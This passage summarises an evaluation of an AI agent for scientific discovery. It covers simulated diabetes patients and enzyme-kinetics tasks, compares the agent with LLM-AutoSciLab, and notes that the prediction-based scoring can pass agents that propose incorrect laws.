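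In a second test, the agent studied virtual patients with diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted in place of some animal trials. After two initial recordings, it chose four combinations of meals and insulin doses from a menu of 48. It then predicted the same patient's blood sugar under 12 combinations it had not tried. With the same number of experiments, its predictions were better than those of standard methods or a language model predicting directly. The agent also outperformed LLM-AutoSciLab on the enzyme tasks, though this comparison covers only the 115 of 171 runs in which LLM-AutoSciLab produced usable results at every stage. An appendix offers some evidence that the experiments the agent chose were better than random ones.

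These tests score an agent's predictions rather than the law it recovers, because different hidden mechanisms can give similar answers about interventions. An agent can therefore pass with the wrong formula, even though the predictions are about new interventions. In one enzyme task, the agent multiplied the correct law by three factors that did not belong, and its error was still below the pass mark. In another, the true rate kept rising as a power of the concentration, but the agent chose a law that levels off and failed. LLM-AutoSciLab passed that task with a formula that included small, false effects of temperature and acidity.
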